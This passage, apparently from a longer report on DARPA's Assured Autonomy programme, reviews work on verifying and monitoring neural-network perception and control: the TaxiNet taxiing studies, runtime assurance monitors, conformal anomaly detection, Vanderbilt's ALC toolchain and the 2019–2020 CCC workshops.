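with a taxi speed $v$ of 5 metres per second and a distance $L$ of 5 metres between the front and back wheels. Putting the extreme values into these equations gives every cell that the aircraft might reach next. Repeating the step shows whether any chain of cells leads off the runway. The method may warn about a path that no aircraft would really take, but it can't overlook one that the model allows.

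Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway, which extended 10 metres either side of the centreline, from any starting position if its heading error was reasonably small. If it started within 10 degrees of the runway's direction, it would settle near the centre within 16 seconds and stay there.

This guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. The researchers sensibly checked the distance from each training image to the nearest generated one, but the training images all came from a simulator and a single stretch of runway. They also excluded the most extreme settings of the two extra numbers, because the generator often produced flawed images there. They left other weather and times of day for future work. The proof therefore does not cover the changes in light that had caused many of TaxiNet's failures.

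The difficulty remained in 2024, when *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* described a generator of this kind as the state of the art and noted that there was no established way to mathematically model the range of images a system might encounter in the real world.

### Probabilities in place of the camera

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) replaces both the camera and the network with a table of probabilities instead of modelling images. The group, from NASA's Ames Research Center, Boeing and two universities, took 11,108 labelled images from Boeing, divided positions into five bands and headings into three, and counted how often TaxiNet put an image in the right group. When the aircraft was pointing straight, for example, the network was right for 67.5% of images and reported a turn to the left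 for 30.4%.

A model checker can combine such a table with the controller and the equations of motion, then calculate the probability that the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees from it. The table is the same size whether the network has a thousand parameters or a billion, so the method can handle large networks. A probability of failure is a weaker result than a proof of safety, but it may be more useful to a regulator than a proof about generated images.

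The researchers also added a guard inside the network. They had found patterns of neuron activity that were associated with errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees, and the guard rejected any image that triggered one of these patterns. About 82% of the images passed, and the network was somewhat more accurate on these: the share of correct headings rose from 70% to 76%. After a rejection the system takes another picture, and it aborts after a set number of rejections in a row.

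In the model, each new picture has the same chance of passing, whatever happened to the last one. Three rejections in a row would occur only about 0.6% of the time ($0.179^3$). On a real taxiway, low sun that spoils one picture will probably spoil the next, so the system might abort much more often than the model predicts.

Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their main results depend on the assumptions that the 11,108 images are representative of those the aircraft will encounter and that this mix of images does not change over time. They tried to account for the limited number of images by calculating confidence intervals, but the calculation could not get beyond four time steps within two hours.

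Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) showed in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that the first assumption can hide large differences in accuracy. They split Boeing's images into bright and dark ones and found that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly for 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case chance of the aircraft straying too far from the line over two successive stretches of 20 time steps each.

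| Light in the two stretches | Start on the line, pointing straight | Start near the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 9.9% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 37.1% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 57.0% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 69.4% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% | 46.2% |

Each column heading describes a starting condition that holds with at least 90% probability. The pooled row is calculated as if the light changed at random at every time step, which doesn't happen on a real runway. For an aircraft that starts on the line, the pooled figure is ten times the true figure in good light and little more than half of it in the dark.

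Splitting the data also makes the result easier to use. "The chance of failure is at most 3% if the light is bright" is the kind of conditional evidence DARPA wanted, and an ordinary light sensor could check the condition. Someone still has to list the conditions that matter, and a smear on the lens, for example, would need its own images and table.

Small risks also add up over a long taxi. If each bright stretch has at most a chance $\epsilon$ of failure, Watson and colleagues' bound for $k$ stretches is

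$$1-(1-\epsilon)^k$$

If $\epsilon$ is 1%, the bound is about 10% for ten stretches and 63% for a hundred. A guarantee that seems strong for 20 time steps can therefore become nearly useless for a whole journey, although the true risk may be well below the bound.

### Stopping the aircraft in time

Collins Aerospace and its partners, Stanford, the University of Minnesota and the Kestrel Institute, took the network as it was and built a runtime assurance system around it. The slides that Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace presented in September 2020 describe four monitors. Three of them estimate the cross-track error without using the network:

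- The GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's velocity as measured by satellite. The system normally prefers this estimate.
- The computer vision monitor finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over when GPS is missing or less accurate, and it also corrects the GPS estimate.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, starting from the last good estimate. The system uses it when the other two are unavailable.

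The fourth monitor checks whether the current image resembles the training data, which helps determine when the system should return to normal operation after an intervention. A selector picks the position estimate with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager then commands the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or stop. The team generated both components from formal specifications, along with proofs that the software meets them. Such proofs are possible because the components follow rules that a person can write down.

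Waiting until the aircraft reaches the edge would be too late, since stopping takes distance. The contingency manager therefore has to act on where the aircraft would end up. In simplified form, it should switch to the backup when the predicted position, plus the distance the backup needs, exceeds the safe limit:

$$|e|+u\,t+d>R$$

Here $e$ is the aircraft's current distance from the centreline, $u$ is the speed of its outward drift, $t$ is how far ahead the monitor predicts, $d$ is how much further sideways the aircraft moves while the backup stops it, and $R$ is the limit.

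In an invented example, an aircraft is 4 metres off centre and drifting outwards at 1.6 metres per second. In two seconds it will be 7.2 metres out. If the backup needs another 3 metres to stop it, the aircraft would come to rest at 10.2 metres, beyond the limit of 10, so the system has to switch to the backup now, while the aircraft is still 6 metres inside the limit.

The same calculation explains the slow command. At half the speed and on the same heading, the aircraft would drift only 1.6 metres in two seconds. Braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so the backup would need about 0.75 metres instead of 3. The total is 6.35 metres, which leaves time for the network's next estimates to improve. Slowing down early can therefore prevent a needless stop on the runway, which the team wanted to avoid.

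To test the system, the team deliberately used badly trained networks. One trained only on morning images had to steer at 4 pm, and another trained only on afternoon images had to steer at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. In the first-phase tests that DARPA reported, the safe response was to steer around an obstacle or, if the camera was obscured, to stop until the aircraft could safely continue.

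These demonstrations show that the switching logic can catch a serious defect. They were individual runs with faults the testers had chosen, so they don't show how often the monitors would miss a failure or stop the aircraft for no reason.

### Does a monitor remove the need to verify the network?

Collins Aerospace argued that the network may still behave unexpectedly, but that the surrounding architecture keeps this from affecting safety. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls runtime assurance the most likely near-term path to certifying advanced controllers, until engineers can prove more about neural networks.

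For the single claim that the aircraft stays on the runway, the argument holds if the monitor locates the aircraft accurately and the backup works as intended, but neither is guaranteed. In the example above, a monitor that estimated the aircraft's position as 3.5 metres instead of 4 would predict a stop at 9.7 metres and take no action. Engineers can add a margin for such errors, but a larger margin causes more unnecessary stops.

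The size of the error depends on the sensors. In an inertial monitor, a constant accelerometer error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a position error of half a metre after 10 seconds and 4.5 metres after 30. The vision monitor does not drift this way, but it probably has some of the network's weaknesses. A conventional edge detector may also fail to find the centreline where a crossing runway obscures it.

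Steering the aircraft requires a more accurate position measurement than supervising the network does. TaxiNet has to hold the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the line, whereas the monitor only has to keep it from going over an edge that is 8 or 10 metres away. GPS can therefore be accurate enough for the monitor but too rough for steering, although at some airports steering by GPS might be the better design.

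This gap makes taxiing well suited to runtime assurance. A network that recognises pedestrians, by contrast, has no obvious rough substitute, and a monitor for it might have to be another perception system that is just as hard to verify. The Collins slides raise the question of whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are simpler to verify than the learned component.

The backup needs scrutiny too. A stopped aircraft can't run off the edge, but on an active runway it is in the way of landing aircraft. The monitoring software can also fail. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis of a neural controller for an aircraft in flight, includes a signal for faults in the assurance module, a second set of safety limits outside that module, and a human pilot ready to take over. Each layer reduces reliance on the one before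 it but must also be verified.

The network's quality also still affects safety, because it determines how often the system needs the backup. In Fremont and colleagues' test scenes, a perfect monitor would have had to intervene in at least 9.1% of runs (one in 11) with the original network, and in about one in 170 with the retrained network that left the runway in 0.6% of runs. If the backup failed once in every 1,000 uses, the aircraft would leave the runway about 91 times per million runs with the original network and six times with the retrained one.

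Using a monitor therefore shifts much of the burden of verification from the network to the monitor, its sensors and the backup. This is often worthwhile, since engineers have long experience of specifying and testing brakes and satellite receivers, but work on the network is still useful because it reduces the number of interventions.

Some later research has tried to supervise the network without an independent measurement of position. Pasareanu (2024), in *Formal Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, proposed working out at design time how the network must behave for the whole system to be safe, then checking its outputs against that specification during operation. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, had the network report a set of possible positions that contains the true one with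 a stated probability. A filter then allowed only the steering actions acceptable from every position in the set. If the set included positions both in the middle and near the left edge, for instance, the filter would rule out a left turn.

In the taxiing study, a filter that allowed only actions acceptable from every position the aircraft might be in lowered the chance of reaching an unsafe state, compared with a filter that relied on the network's single best estimate. Sometimes no action is acceptable from all of those positions, and the aircraft has to stop or hand over to a person. The intended safety property covers only one action at a time and assumes perfect perception afterwards. The stated probability holds only if new images come from the same distribution as those used for calibration. That is hard to ensure, because the filter affects where the aircraft goes and so which images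 the camera takes.

### Where the problem went next

Collins Aerospace then took on collision avoidance, a task without a camera. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a system in which a neural network and a conventional planner each propose a route around another aircraft. Runtime assurance software predicts where both aircraft would go and selects a route. The team tested the software with a deliberately defective network, and *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, also by Cofer, reports a flight demonstration of runtime assurance for collision avoidance.

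Because this task involves only a few numbers about each aircraft's position and motion, the company could also analyse the network directly. Using a verification tool, it confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from another flying in the same direction when the two were dangerously close, within 2,750 metres. It also found that the aircraft failed to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Nobody had produced a comparable result for TaxiNet's full-size images.

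Cofer made the same distinction. He thought that small networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs could eventually meet aviation's strictest assurance levels, but he explicitly excluded networks that take images as input. He noted that neural networks are most useful in aviation for perception, which is also where they are hardest to verify.

Boeing nevertheless kept working on automated taxiing. In an undated *Aviation Week* article, *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, Warwick reports that the company demonstrated a machine-learning system on a Cessna Caravan at NASA Ames. The demonstration was part of a joint project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency to establish what regulators should require of safety-related AI.

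Researchers still use the problem as a benchmark. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) cites Fremont and colleagues along with other TaxiNet studies. An annual contest for verification tools included Katz and colleagues' joined network in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). Contestants must determine whether the network's output stays within a margin of that of a simpler linear model. The benchmark takes four numbers as input, so it tests progress in verifying networks but not whether the generated images resemble a real runway.

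DARPA was only one of the funders of this work. Fremont and colleagues credited Assured Autonomy alongside another DARPA programme, the National Science Foundation and Toyota. Katz and colleagues credited NASA and the National Science Foundation, although their university was also a partner in Collins Aerospace's DARPA project. Researchers with other funding took up the taxiing problem while the programme was still running, and researchers were still using it more than four years after the programme's planned end.

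## The Vanderbilt project

A project at Vanderbilt University tried to connect the methods that most of the taxiing studies tried one at a time. A proof about a network, the records of the network's training and a monitor's reading during a mission would all support the same assurance case. The university's Institute for Software Integrated Systems called the project Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems, or ALC. Gabor Karsai led the project and described its aim as turning the assurance argument into "a dynamic, operational concept".

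DARPA paid for the work. According to HigherGov's *FA875018C0089*, the award in April 2018 was worth $7.2 million and was due to end in April 2022. It later grew to $9.9 million and ran until August 2024. HRL's contract was also extended by 28 months, so DARPA probably prolonged at least part of the programme rather than a single contract.

### From a diagram to a vehicle

The toolchain follows the order in which engineers would build a vehicle, for example one that inspects a pipeline on the seabed. *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, a set of slides by Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues, starts with a model of the system. An engineer draws the sonars, thrusters, control software and neural networks as blocks, along with the messages that pass between them. The tools then generate the outline of the program from the diagram. According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal's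 *ALC Toolchain* page, the models also cover requirements and hazards, with links between them, so an engineer can look up which parts of the vehicle a hazard involves.

The engineer next generates training data by choosing a version of the vehicle and a range of conditions, and the tools run a simulation for each combination. The tools then train the network on the results and record the settings, the data, and the network's initial and final weights. An engineer who later discovers an error in the simulated sonar can find every network trained on the faulty data and repeat the training. Continual assurance requires such records each time engineers retrain a network.

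The third step is verification, mainly with a tool called NNV that Taylor Johnson's group at Vanderbilt developed. NNV passes a set of inputs through a network, layer by layer, and calculates a set that contains every possible output. If nothing in that output set violates the requirement, the requirement holds for all the inputs. As in the taxiing proofs, the calculated set is often larger than the true one, so the group devised a way of describing sets that keeps the excess small.

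Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)*, the project's web page, set a target of checking networks as large as VGG16 in under 60 minutes. VGG16 is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and Karsai and colleagues reported a proof about it that took less than ten minutes on one processor core. The proof showed only that the classifier's answer stays the same when someone adds a particular noise pattern to the image, scaled down to at most two hundred-millionths of its original strength, which is far too faint to see. The computation is impressive, but the proof doesn't cover changes caused by mud or poor light.

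For the underwater vehicle, the group verified a smaller network that chooses speed and heading from six numbers, including the positions of the pipe and any obstacle. They showed the vehicle would not hit an obstacle within one control step. As with the small-input version of the taxiing problem, the proof did not cover the hardest part, which here was turning a sonar image into those numbers.

The fourth step is the assurance case, which engineers draw as a tree of claims. *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020) explains that each node can link to a system model, a test result or a proof. A claim that the network keeps the pipeline in view could link to the trials that measured this. Engineers can also set a rule for combining evidence, such as accepting a claim if two of its three supports hold.

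Finally, the tools train an assurance monitor for the network and install both on the vehicle. Karsai and colleagues also built a monitor that does not use the network's inputs and instead calculates everywhere the vehicle could go next under the current command. They tried it on a one-tenth-scale racing car that drove at 1 metre per second and steered by camera. If the calculated region touched an obstacle, a simpler controller took over and drove at 0.7 metres per second. The car hit obstacles without this check and avoided them with it. Over 20 runs with each of two learned controllers, the check added about 7 to 20 milliseconds on average.

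DARPA reported that Northrop Grumman's underwater vehicle, which used these tools in the first-phase tests, needed significantly less time and energy and completed in one mission work that usually takes several. These are benefits of autonomy more than of assurance, and DARPA didn't report how often the monitors raised an alarm or whether the alarms were correct.

### Measuring how unusual an image is

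Vanderbilt's monitors check whether an input resembles the training data, using a method called inductive conformal anomaly detection. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) applied it to camera images in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*.

The engineer first sets aside some examples, called the calibration set, that play no part in training. A scoring function then gives each of them a number for how unusual it is compared with the training data. When a new image arrives, the monitor scores it in the same way and calculates

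$$p=\frac{(\text{number of calibration scores at least as high})+1}{n+1}$$

where $n$ is the size of the calibration set. Suppose that there are 99 calibration images and two of them score at least as high as the new one. Then $p=(2+1)/(99+1)=0.03$. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever $p$ is 0.05 or less would do so here, but one with a threshold of 0.01 would not.

If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 3% chance of being among the top three. A threshold of 0.05 therefore gives false alarms on at most 5% of ordinary images, however good or bad the scoring function is. The 1s added in the formula count the new image itself. Cai and Koutsoukos left them out, which would give 2/99 in the example. With the 2,040 calibration images in their main experiment, the omission changes $p$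 by less than 0.0005.

The guarantee depends on the new images resembling the calibration images. If engineers calibrate a monitor on clear mornings and use it at dusk, the new images are no longer equally likely to take each place, and almost all of them might trigger an alarm. The engineers may want those alarms, but the mathematics limits false alarms only in familiar conditions. It doesn't limit how many unfamiliar images the monitor misses, which depends on the scoring function and which engineers have to measure by experiment.

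### From single images to a sequence

A camera that takes 20 images a second would set off a false alarm every five seconds on average, even with a threshold of 0.01. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore combined several values of $p$ into one number:

$$M=\int_0^1\prod_{i=1}^{N}\epsilon\,p_i^{\epsilon-1}\,d\epsilon$$

$M$ becomes large only when many of the values are small. With $\epsilon$ fixed at 0.5, for example, each value $p$ multiplies the total by $0.5/\sqrt{p}$, so ten values of 0.03 give about 40,000, while ten values of 0.5 give about 0.03. The integral averages over all settings of $\epsilon$, so nobody has to choose one. A single $p$ of zero would make $M$ infinite, which is another reason to keep the added ones.

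They tried two ways of getting the values. The first uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It usually reconstructs familiar images better than strange ones, so the reconstruction error serves as the score. For each camera image, the monitor makes several slightly different reconstructions and scores each one. It then adds up the evidence over successive images and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. The second uses a network that maps familiar images close to a central point and scores each image by its distance from that point. Here, $M$ combines the most recent images.

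Neither way fully preserves the guarantee. Successive camera images are nearly identical, and Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledged that their values of $p$ might not be independent. They treated the values from the autoencoder as independent, but several reconstructions of one odd image will probably all be odd. In one simulation, a harmless speed limit sign lowered the values until the car had passed it. The limit on false alarms therefore applies to single images but not strictly to the final alarm, whose threshold they set by trial.

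The researchers' main test used a simulated car travelling at 90 to 100 kilometres per hour towards a stopped car about 100 metres ahead. A neural network estimated the distance from camera images, and a learned controller applied the brakes. The network had trained on 8,160 images with little or no rain. The rain stayed within that range in 108 of the 200 test episodes and became heavier in the other 92. In one of the episodes with heavier rain, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 metres and the car crashed.

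| Monitor | False alarms in 108 episodes | Missed in 92 episodes | Average delay | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, 5 reconstructions | 0–2 | 0 | 0.90–0.99 s | 19 ms |
| Autoencoder, 10 reconstructions | 0 | 0 | 0.93–0.97 s | 37 ms |
| Autoencoder, 20 reconstructions | 0–2 | 0 | 0.88–0.92 s | 75 ms |
| Distance from centre, 5 images | 1–2 | 0 | 0.76–1.04 s | 2 ms |
| Distance from centre, 10 images | 0–1 | 0 | 0.72–0.89 s | 2 ms |
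| Distance from centre, 20 images | 0–1 | 0 | 0.60–0.66 s | 2 ms |

The ranges cover two threshold settings for each monitor. A new image arrived every 50 milliseconds, so the autoencoder with 20 reconstructions was too slow, even on a desktop computer with a graphics processor. The distance method took less time than the braking network, which needed about 4 milliseconds.

At its starting speed, the car travels about 18 metres during a delay of 0.66 seconds. The effect on safety may be smaller than that distance implies, because the delay is measured from the moment the rain exceeds the training range, when the distance estimates may still be fairly accurate.

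The error rates are encouraging but come from a small test. With no misses in 92 episodes, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Cai and Koutsoukos describe one episode that lasted seven seconds. If that was typical, the 108 ordinary episodes add up to less than 13 minutes of driving, and a monitor with no false alarms in that time could still average one about every four minutes. They also don't mention using separate episodes to choose the thresholds, so the results may look somewhat better than they would on new episodes.

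In another test, the researchers used lines painted on the road to mislead a self-driving car. The monitor raised an alarm in all 105 episodes, but the car crashed in only 69 of them. The monitor detected that the images were unusual but did not distinguish the dangerous ones from the harmless ones.

In *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koutsoukos tried to reduce this problem by giving more weight to the parts of an image that influence the network's answer. An unfamiliar cloud would then matter less than an unfamiliar object on the road. He also described a harder test on Boeing's airport images, in which a monitor that had seen only aircraft and ground vehicles had to flag people as new. It achieved an area under the ROC curve of about 0.85, which means a random image of a person would look more unusual to it than a random image of a familiar object about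 85% of the time. This test used single images, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the braking results, but it suggests that heavy rain in a simulator was fairly easy to detect.

### From an alarm to an estimate of risk

*ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses monitor readings to estimate a vehicle's accident rate and updates the estimate during operation. An alarm alone doesn't measure the danger, since a strange image matters much more next to a rock than in open water.

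They began with a bow-tie diagram, a common tool in safety engineering. Threats are on the left, the moment when control is lost is in the middle, and the consequences are on the right. Barriers along the paths can stop a threat from developing further. For a car, the threats might be pedestrians and slow vehicles. The first barrier is the learned controller, which should slow down in time, and the second is an automatic brake that relies on radar. The estimated collision rate in conditions $s$ is

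$$R(\text{collision}\mid s)=\left[\sum_t R(t\mid s)\,\bigl(1-P_t(s)\bigr)\right]\bigl(1-P_{\text{brake}}(s)\bigr)$$

where $R(t\mid s)$ is how often threat $t$ occurs, $P_t(s)$ is the chance that the learned controller deals with it, and $P_{\text{brake}}(s)$ is the chance that the automatic brake works.

In an invented example, a car meets two slow vehicles a minute. Its controller handles 90% of them, and the brake prevents a collision with 80% of the rest. The collision rate is $2\times0.1\times0.2=0.04$ per minute, or one every 25 minutes. If a monitor detects glare, and the controller is known to handle only half of slow vehicles in glare, the estimate rises to 0.2 per minute, or one every five minutes.

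Hartsell and colleagues measured the success rates in 300 simulated scenes where the only threat was a slow or stopped vehicle, counting how often the controller failed under each condition. The conditions were the readings of seven monitors: a blur detector and an obstruction detector for each of three cameras, and an autoencoder monitor for unfamiliar images. They combined the separate effects by assuming the conditions were independent.

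To test the estimates, Hartsell and colleagues ran the car 608 times across 46 scenes with different weather and camera faults. The estimated and actual collision rates rose together, though the estimates were too high in the worst conditions. They also compared their method with a constant estimate of 0.829 collisions per minute, a demanding baseline because it was the true average for those same runs. The changing estimate fitted the results better by 30.9 units of log-likelihood. This is very strong evidence that it was informative, though on average it gave only about 5% more probability to each run's actual outcome.

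A car that collides almost once a minute is also much easier to study than one safe enough for the road. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledged that accidents in a finished system result from rare combinations of faults, which random simulation would seldom produce. They proposed searching for these combinations deliberately in later work.

The risk calculation took only 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supplied its inputs raised the time for each control cycle from 24 to 217 milliseconds and graphics memory use from 47% to 87%. The car could then update its controls fewer than five times a second instead of about 40. This time overhead was far above even DARPA's first-phase target.

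The underwater results were preliminary. In simulation, a BlueROV2, a small commercial underwater vehicle, followed a pipeline while avoiding obstacles. When one thruster lost power, the estimated chance of a collision rose to 25%, then fell to 15% after the software redistributed the work among the other thrusters. Hartsell and colleagues were still checking such estimates against large numbers of runs.

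Engineers link the risk estimate to the assurance case by setting a maximum acceptable risk for each hazard. When the estimate exceeds that maximum, the matching claim no longer holds and the vehicle can stop or surface.

### Does such a number count as assurance?

Vanderbilt University calls the output of its monitors an "assurance measure" that indicates how far to trust the network. Taken literally, the term is too strong, because assurance concerns how a system will behave, whereas $p$ measures how familiar an input is. A network can be wrong about a familiar image, as Cai and Koutsoukos themselves pointed out, and right about an unfamiliar one.

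The risk estimate comes closer, because it is a prediction about accidents that engineers can check. But it depends on assumptions that are hard to verify at sea, such as that the barriers fail independently once the known conditions are taken into account. In the example above, the controller fails in 10% of encounters and the brake in 20%, so if the failures are independent, both fail in 2%. If an unnoticed cause made the brake fail every time the controller did, both would fail in 10% of encounters, and the true risk would be five times the estimate.

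The developers say the number was always meant to be used with other safeguards. Cai and Koutsoukos wrote that engineers must combine monitoring with verification at design time, and that an alarm should lead to a different controller or a human taking over. Hartsell and colleagues use the estimate to update one claim in a larger argument, which must also justify the choice of hazards and the response to them. They listed confidence bounds on the estimate as future work.

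This answer seems right in principle. A speedometer doesn't make a car safe either, but a safety argument can use its reading if someone has shown that it is accurate and that the driver will respond to it. The project lacked this kind of evidence for the learned parts. The driving experiments showed that the monitors and risk estimates were informative in a simulator, but an assurance case for a real vehicle would need to show how well they work in the water where it operates.

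*Assurance Monitoring of Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems Using Inductive Conformal Prediction* (Boursinos and Koutsoukos, 2021) partly closed the gap for networks that sort inputs into categories. Its monitor limits the rate of wrong answers as well as the rate of false alarms, and gives no single answer when it can't choose one. The limit still applies only to data that resemble the calibration set.

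### The tools after the programme

DARPA's promise of public tools led to the website assured-autonomy.org, which was still online in September 2026. Its tool list has about 25 entries from across the programme, including Vanderbilt's toolchain, NNV, ReSonAte and Berkeley's VerifAI. The list shows no dates, so an entry is weak evidence that a tool is maintained.

NNV is still being developed. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, recorded a change to its code on 22 January 2026. *NNV 3.0 Summary*, by Johnson's research group VeriVITAL, describes support for new kinds of network, more than 800 automated tests, and uses in power grids and malware detection. Johnson and two Vanderbilt colleagues also helped to write *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which covers a competition between verification tools.

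CPS-VO's *Welcome to the Verification Tool Library*, a wider catalogue for researchers, still includes the full toolchain, but there is no public evidence of new development comparable to NNV's. This is common for integrated research software, because adopting a toolchain means changing how a whole system is designed, while a verification tool does one job that people elsewhere also need.

One of the toolchain's central ideas continued in a newer tool, CAID, which keeps an assurance case up to date as developers change the software. *Towards the Co-evolution of Models, Code, and Assurance Cases* (Meijer, Mahadevan and colleagues) uses the example of an underwater vehicle that must always keep enough battery charge to return home. CAID links that requirement to the code that estimates the remaining charge, the tests of that code and the safety claim that relies on them. If a programmer changes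 the code, the tool can show which claims need to be reviewed. *Developing and Maintaining the Assurance of Software with Open-Source Components* (Karsai, 2024) gives the same DARPA contract number as the original project.

CAID applies to any safety-critical software, with or without neural networks, so it moved the work some way from the problem DARPA had set. Vanderbilt University's *CAID tool framework available* announced it as an open-source prototype, with a demonstration on the ARCOS Tool Portal, a separate website from the one the programme had created.

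People outside Vanderbilt have also used some of the results. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) used the underwater vehicle's assurance case as one of its test examples. But the larger goal remains open. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues still described the separation between assurance during development and in operation as a significant challenge for "assured autonomy", and proposed their own framework to overcome it.

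### Where the people went

Karsai, Koutsoukos and Johnson stayed at Vanderbilt and continued related work with DARPA funding. Vanderbilt's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)* describes a project led by Karsai and Koutsoukos on components that combine neural networks with explicit rules. DARPA had proposed this combination as a remedy for brittle learned components. Karsai and Johnson lead a continuation of the project, in which Vanderbilt is building a test framework and a small autonomous drone. The university also hosted the third Conference on Assured Autonomy in October 2024.

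Neema's career connects the project to DARPA even more closely. He was a senior research scientist at the same Vanderbilt institute before he joined DARPA in July 2016, according to DARPA's *Dr. Sandeep Neema*, a staff page from his early time at the agency. According to a later DARPA biography, *Dr Sandeep Neema*, he held his Vanderbilt professorship from August 2020 and left the agency in September 2022, so the two positions overlapped by about two years.

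DARPA often recruits programme managers from the research communities it funds, and Vanderbilt won its contract in an open competition. There is no evidence that Neema influenced the choice. But the institute already worked on cyber-physical systems, and Neema had been a researcher there before he designed the programme and later returned to run the institute. Vanderbilt's long attachment to assured autonomy is therefore weak evidence that the name could spread by itself.

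He chaired the institute's new governing council, as Vanderbilt University's *Executive Council established to lead engineering institute* reported, and then became the institute's director. His later work has stayed close to the subject. SoS-VO's *Neurosymbolic Autonomous Agents for Cyber-Defense* describes his project on software agents that defend computer networks, including methods for assuring them. With Amazon Web Services, he also organised a competition for students and researchers, which Almeida and Neema announced in *Mission Autonomy Hackathon at Vanderbilt (Oct 6–10, 2025)*.

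In September 2026 the institute changed its name to the Institute for Convergent Software Integrated Systems. The new name does not refer to assurance or autonomy. Vanderbilt University's *About Us* says the institute's founders chose not to name it after a 1990s technology because "technology waves are transient", and credits both planning and talent for its survival through several funding cycles.

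## The Computing Community Consortium workshops and report, 2019 to 2020

Vanderbilt's researchers used the name "assured autonomy" under a DARPA contract. From October 2019, a much wider group of researchers and officials adopted it at three workshops run by the Computing Community Consortium (CCC). The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds the CCC, which is part of the Computing Research Association. Ufuk Topcu, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, chaired the seven organisers, who published a report in October 2020.

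The CCC brings computing researchers together to work out what their community should study next, but does not carry out research itself. One of its goals, according to its blog page *Posts Tagged 'Assured Autonomy'*, is to "move challenges and visions toward funding initiatives". In Rip and Voß's terms, its job is to launch fragile proposals. Its *CCC Overview Presentation* (2019) reports more than 58 such activities in ten years, and recently about eight a year. The CCC's choice of a subject is therefore weak evidence that the subject had become a field.

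### Who asked for the workshops

The request came from the government. Topcu's slides about the report list two working groups of the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program (NITRD), which coordinates computing research across federal agencies. One group covered intelligent robotics and autonomous systems, and the other covered "networked physical systems", roughly what this field calls cyber-physical systems.

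DARPA belonged to the second group, but NITRD's supplement to the president's budget for fiscal 2021 credits the workshops to seven other agencies: the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Department of Homeland Security, the Federal Highway Administration, NASA, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the NSF. The supplement also includes "assured autonomy" in one of the second group's priorities, as if it were an ordinary category of work. The group could have picked up the phrase from DARPA or from NASA, which was also a member.

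The report lists 75 participants, none of them from DARPA. The CCC's total of more than 100 contributors presumably includes people who joined separate panels or commented on drafts. Some of the 75 worked for DARPA's contractors. Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace, whose team built the taxiing monitors, attended the first and third workshops. John Launchbury of Galois, which had its own project under the programme, attended the first.

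The first workshop's safety panel listed Assured Autonomy among the defence programmes exploring new approaches, according to *Panel Summaries and Notes* (Humphrey, Shrobe and colleagues, 2020). Cofer described the programme's research on test generation and formal methods. People who knew the programme well thus brought it into the discussions, but there is no evidence that DARPA proposed or funded the workshops.

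### From vehicles to hospitals

The first workshop took place in Arlington, Virginia, in October 2019 and focused on problems. At the second, in Phoenix in February 2020, participants discussed which existing methods might solve them. The third, held online in July 2020, was meant to produce a roadmap for "building and refining research and development programs", according to the Computing Community Consortium's *Assured Autonomy #3* (2020).

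Much of the first workshop covered the same topics as DARPA's programme. The safety panel used DO-178C, the aviation software standard, to illustrate why older tests fail on neural networks. The standard requires engineers to show that their tests have exercised the code. In ordinary software this takes many tests, because different inputs send the program down different branches. A neural network puts every image through much the same arithmetic, so a single image can satisfy the requirement but reveal almost nothing about how the network will handle other images.

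Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University had already seen that safety devices can keep a machine from finishing its job, a problem DARPA reported in 2022. He distinguished safety, meaning that no loss occurs, from permissiveness, the range of actions a system can take while its safety guarantee still holds.

The requirements could also conflict. Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, who had worked on self-driving cars, showed a video from Singapore in which a car had to cross a solid line to get past illegally parked vehicles. Proving that the car never crosses such a line would have meant verifying the wrong requirement. She proposed ranking the rules, so that a car unable to obey all of them breaks the least important.

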